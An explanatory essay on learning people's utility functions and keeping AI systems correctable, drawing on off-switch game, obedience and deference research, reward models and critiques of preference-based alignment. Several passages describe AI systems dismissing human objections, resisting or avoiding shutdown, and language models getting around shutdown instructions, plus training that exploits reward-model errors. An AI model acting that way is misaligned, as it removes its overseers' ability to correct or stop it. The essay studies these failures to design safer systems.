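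In a later version of the game, the system learns the person's utilities from their stated preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when the person sometimes errs, the system will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about their utility function. An assistant that stores only its best estimate of w fails this condition. Forced choices cause a further problem, because someone who finds two options impossible to compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The system will treat this as evidence that they make mistakes, which gives it less reason to listen to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable.

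### A tight set that is wrong

The assistant keeps asking questions until the set of feasible utility functions is small. As the set shrinks, the assistant becomes more confident in its recommendation and has less reason to listen when the person objects. Ignoring the remaining objections does the person little harm if the formula is right, since most of them are then mistakes, but they may be the only sign that the formula is wrong.

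The person who judges each flat by its worse feature much prefers flat H to flat G, but every w that fitted their answers favoured G. If they now object to G, an assistant that assumes a sensitivity of 20 can dismiss the objection as a slip, because at that sensitivity someone with a w of 0.5 would choose H by mistake 12% of the time.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in simulations where a person gave orders and a robot inferred the person's weights from them. The robot then did whatever was best under its estimate, even if the latest order was to do something else. With the right list of features, it did better than a robot that always obeyed, because it could overrule the person's mistakes. When features were missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. Extra, irrelevant features made it more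 obedient, but it still did better than the obedient robot.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys at first and checks, for each order separately, whether any weights would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail, the list of features is probably wrong and the robot should keep obeying. The test would catch the error in the flat example if A, B and H were available. The person would ask for H, but no w makes H the best of the three, since B is better whenever w is below about 0.58 and A is better whenever w is above about 0.44. The test is less useful for a formula with many weights, because such a formula can fit almost any single order.

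The "problem of fully updated deference" extends the worry to much more capable systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, raised it in reply to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. A system that is uncertain about people's preferences can learn more about them by watching people. Once it has learned all it can, it gains nothing more by deferring, and if none of the utility functions it considered was right, it will pursue a wrong one. It may even resist being switched off before then, so that it can finish learning and act. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.

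Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the problem comes from leaving the true function out of those the system considers. If the system starts by giving it some probability and learns properly, it will end up close to the truth, and its refusal to switch off will then be good for people. This seems correct, but it makes safety depend on someone having included the true function, and the ability to correct the system was supposed to protect people in case nobody had.

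### Keeping the system correctable

The results from Milli and colleagues suggest using a wider class of formulas. Adding features and interactions makes the set more likely to contain the true function and keeps the system uncertain for longer. It also requires more questions, and the designer can add only features that somebody has thought of. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, adds that no real system could reason about every possible world and set of values, so it would need approximations, any of which could contain errors.

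Another idea, making the system permanently uncertain, gives it a reason to defer only if it can learn from the person's objections. Suppose the assistant believes that w is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7 and that nothing the person says will reveal which. It will choose flat C, which has the highest average utility, and ignore any objection. But if the assistant can learn from objections, its uncertainty won't last.

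A designer can instead limit what the system may do, whatever it has learned. Carey considers a system with a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error leads to a loss of 50, while the most anyone can gain is 2. The faulty system ignores a shutdown instruction because it calculates that carrying on is better. If the designers hard-code it to obey, the average result for people can be positive. But if the system can avoid situations where people can press the shutdown button, it will. Compensating it for being switched off works only when avoiding the button has some disadvantage for the system, so even a tiny benefit from avoiding it brings the problem back.

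Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority. If obeying merely added a fixed amount to the system's utility, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. Under their rule, the system first compares options by whether they respect the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No improvement in the flat could then justify ignoring an instruction to stop. This violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition, because the system wouldn't accept even a tiny probability of disobedience in return for a better flat. An ordinary utility function therefore can't represent its preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every problem where the system could be switched off or could tamper with its own rewards.

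As evidence for this concern, Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including the now superseded GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction to finish a task. Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority would help only if the system recognised them and didn't stop people from giving them. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule would be hard for a system to learn from preference data, since whether the person wants a shutdown depends on what they have just said. The designers would probably have to supply the rule.

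### Reward models as utility functions

The reward models used to train language models are already fitted utility functions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* as parametric functions that developers fit to comparisons between pairs of outputs. The usual response model is the logistic one from the flat example, but a neural network with very many parameters replaces w.

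The reward model's many parameters let it represent thresholds and interactions that a linear formula would miss. They also give it more ways to be wrong about outputs unlike those people compared, and training the language model to find outputs with high scores can exploit these errors. Van Roy writes that reward models often work better than rewards written by hand, but that systems still find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Standard training also produces a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, so a system acting on it lacks the reason to wait for approval that uncertainty provides in the off-switch game.

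The flat assistant asks one person many questions, but developers often collect comparisons without recording who made them, and each person may contribute only one. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person can be enough to find the output with the highest average utility. However, developers can't learn from one comparison each how much people's utilities vary, so they can't tell whether a minority strongly dislikes that output. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full range of preferences. These results assume that everyone's utility is linear, that everyone's weights have the same overall size, and that the questioner can construct any trade-off. Because of these assumptions, the results don't contradict the earlier finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that average utilities can't always be learned from comparisons alone.

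Developers also put the values they want into words. In one method, which Van Roy discusses, people write principles and an AI system judges how well outputs follow them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, and in October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. A written principle can cover something that the comparisons never tested. For someone looking for a flat, "Tell me about any defects" would cover damp even if no question had mentioned it. But written principles rarely specify how much of one good is worth giving up for another, which is what comparisons measure.

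### The case against preferences as the target

Some critics object to using preferences as the target at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject four assumptions that they consider common in the field:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility.
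- Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that people build their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values can't be measured on a common scale. It describes reward learning as suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. It proposes that a general assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, agreed on by the people the assistant affects.

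To see how common such assumptions are, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They found that 79% didn't define values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% specified which group's values they meant. The sample was likely to contain many papers of this kind, because Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, all on training with human feedback, and collected work that cited them. The percentages are also approximate, because the two readers who assessed each paper agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined value.

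The criticism applies more strongly to a single utility function for everything than to the flat assistant. Someone looking for a flat has to trade quiet against the commute, even if they dislike putting a number on it. A standard for good assistants can require the assistant to mention damp, ask before signing and accept a refusal, but it can't determine whether this person should live in A or C. For that, the assistant still has to learn something like w. The two approaches can be combined if the standard governs the assistant's behaviour and elicitation supplies the details of what a particular person wants.

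Stuart Armstrong has defended a more ambitious use of utility functions, though he agrees with critics that people's preferences are contradictory, changeable and often incomplete. He would collect these preferences from ordinary situations, weight them by strength, and adjust them by what people think of their own preferences, such as a wish to be less bothered by noise. He would then combine them into a single utility function. He argues that an agent without a utility function will probably come under pressure to develop one, so it's better to begin with an adequate function than to let events determine it. He doesn't think utility functions are good in themselves.

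For preferences central to a person's identity, Armstrong suggests a formula close to the minimum of several scores instead of a simple sum, so that a large gain on one can't make up for the collapse of another. The person who judges each flat by its worse feature already combines scores this way. Such a formula would have protected the daylight in the flat design, provided that daylight was on the list. Armstrong also expects that with very large resources, most values could be well satisfied with little loss to the others.

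Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute Armstrong's starting point, arguing that a rational agent doesn't need a single consistent utility function and that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent only within a limited area. Armstrong notes that people may object to any synthesis a system shows them, simply because they don't like being told what they want.
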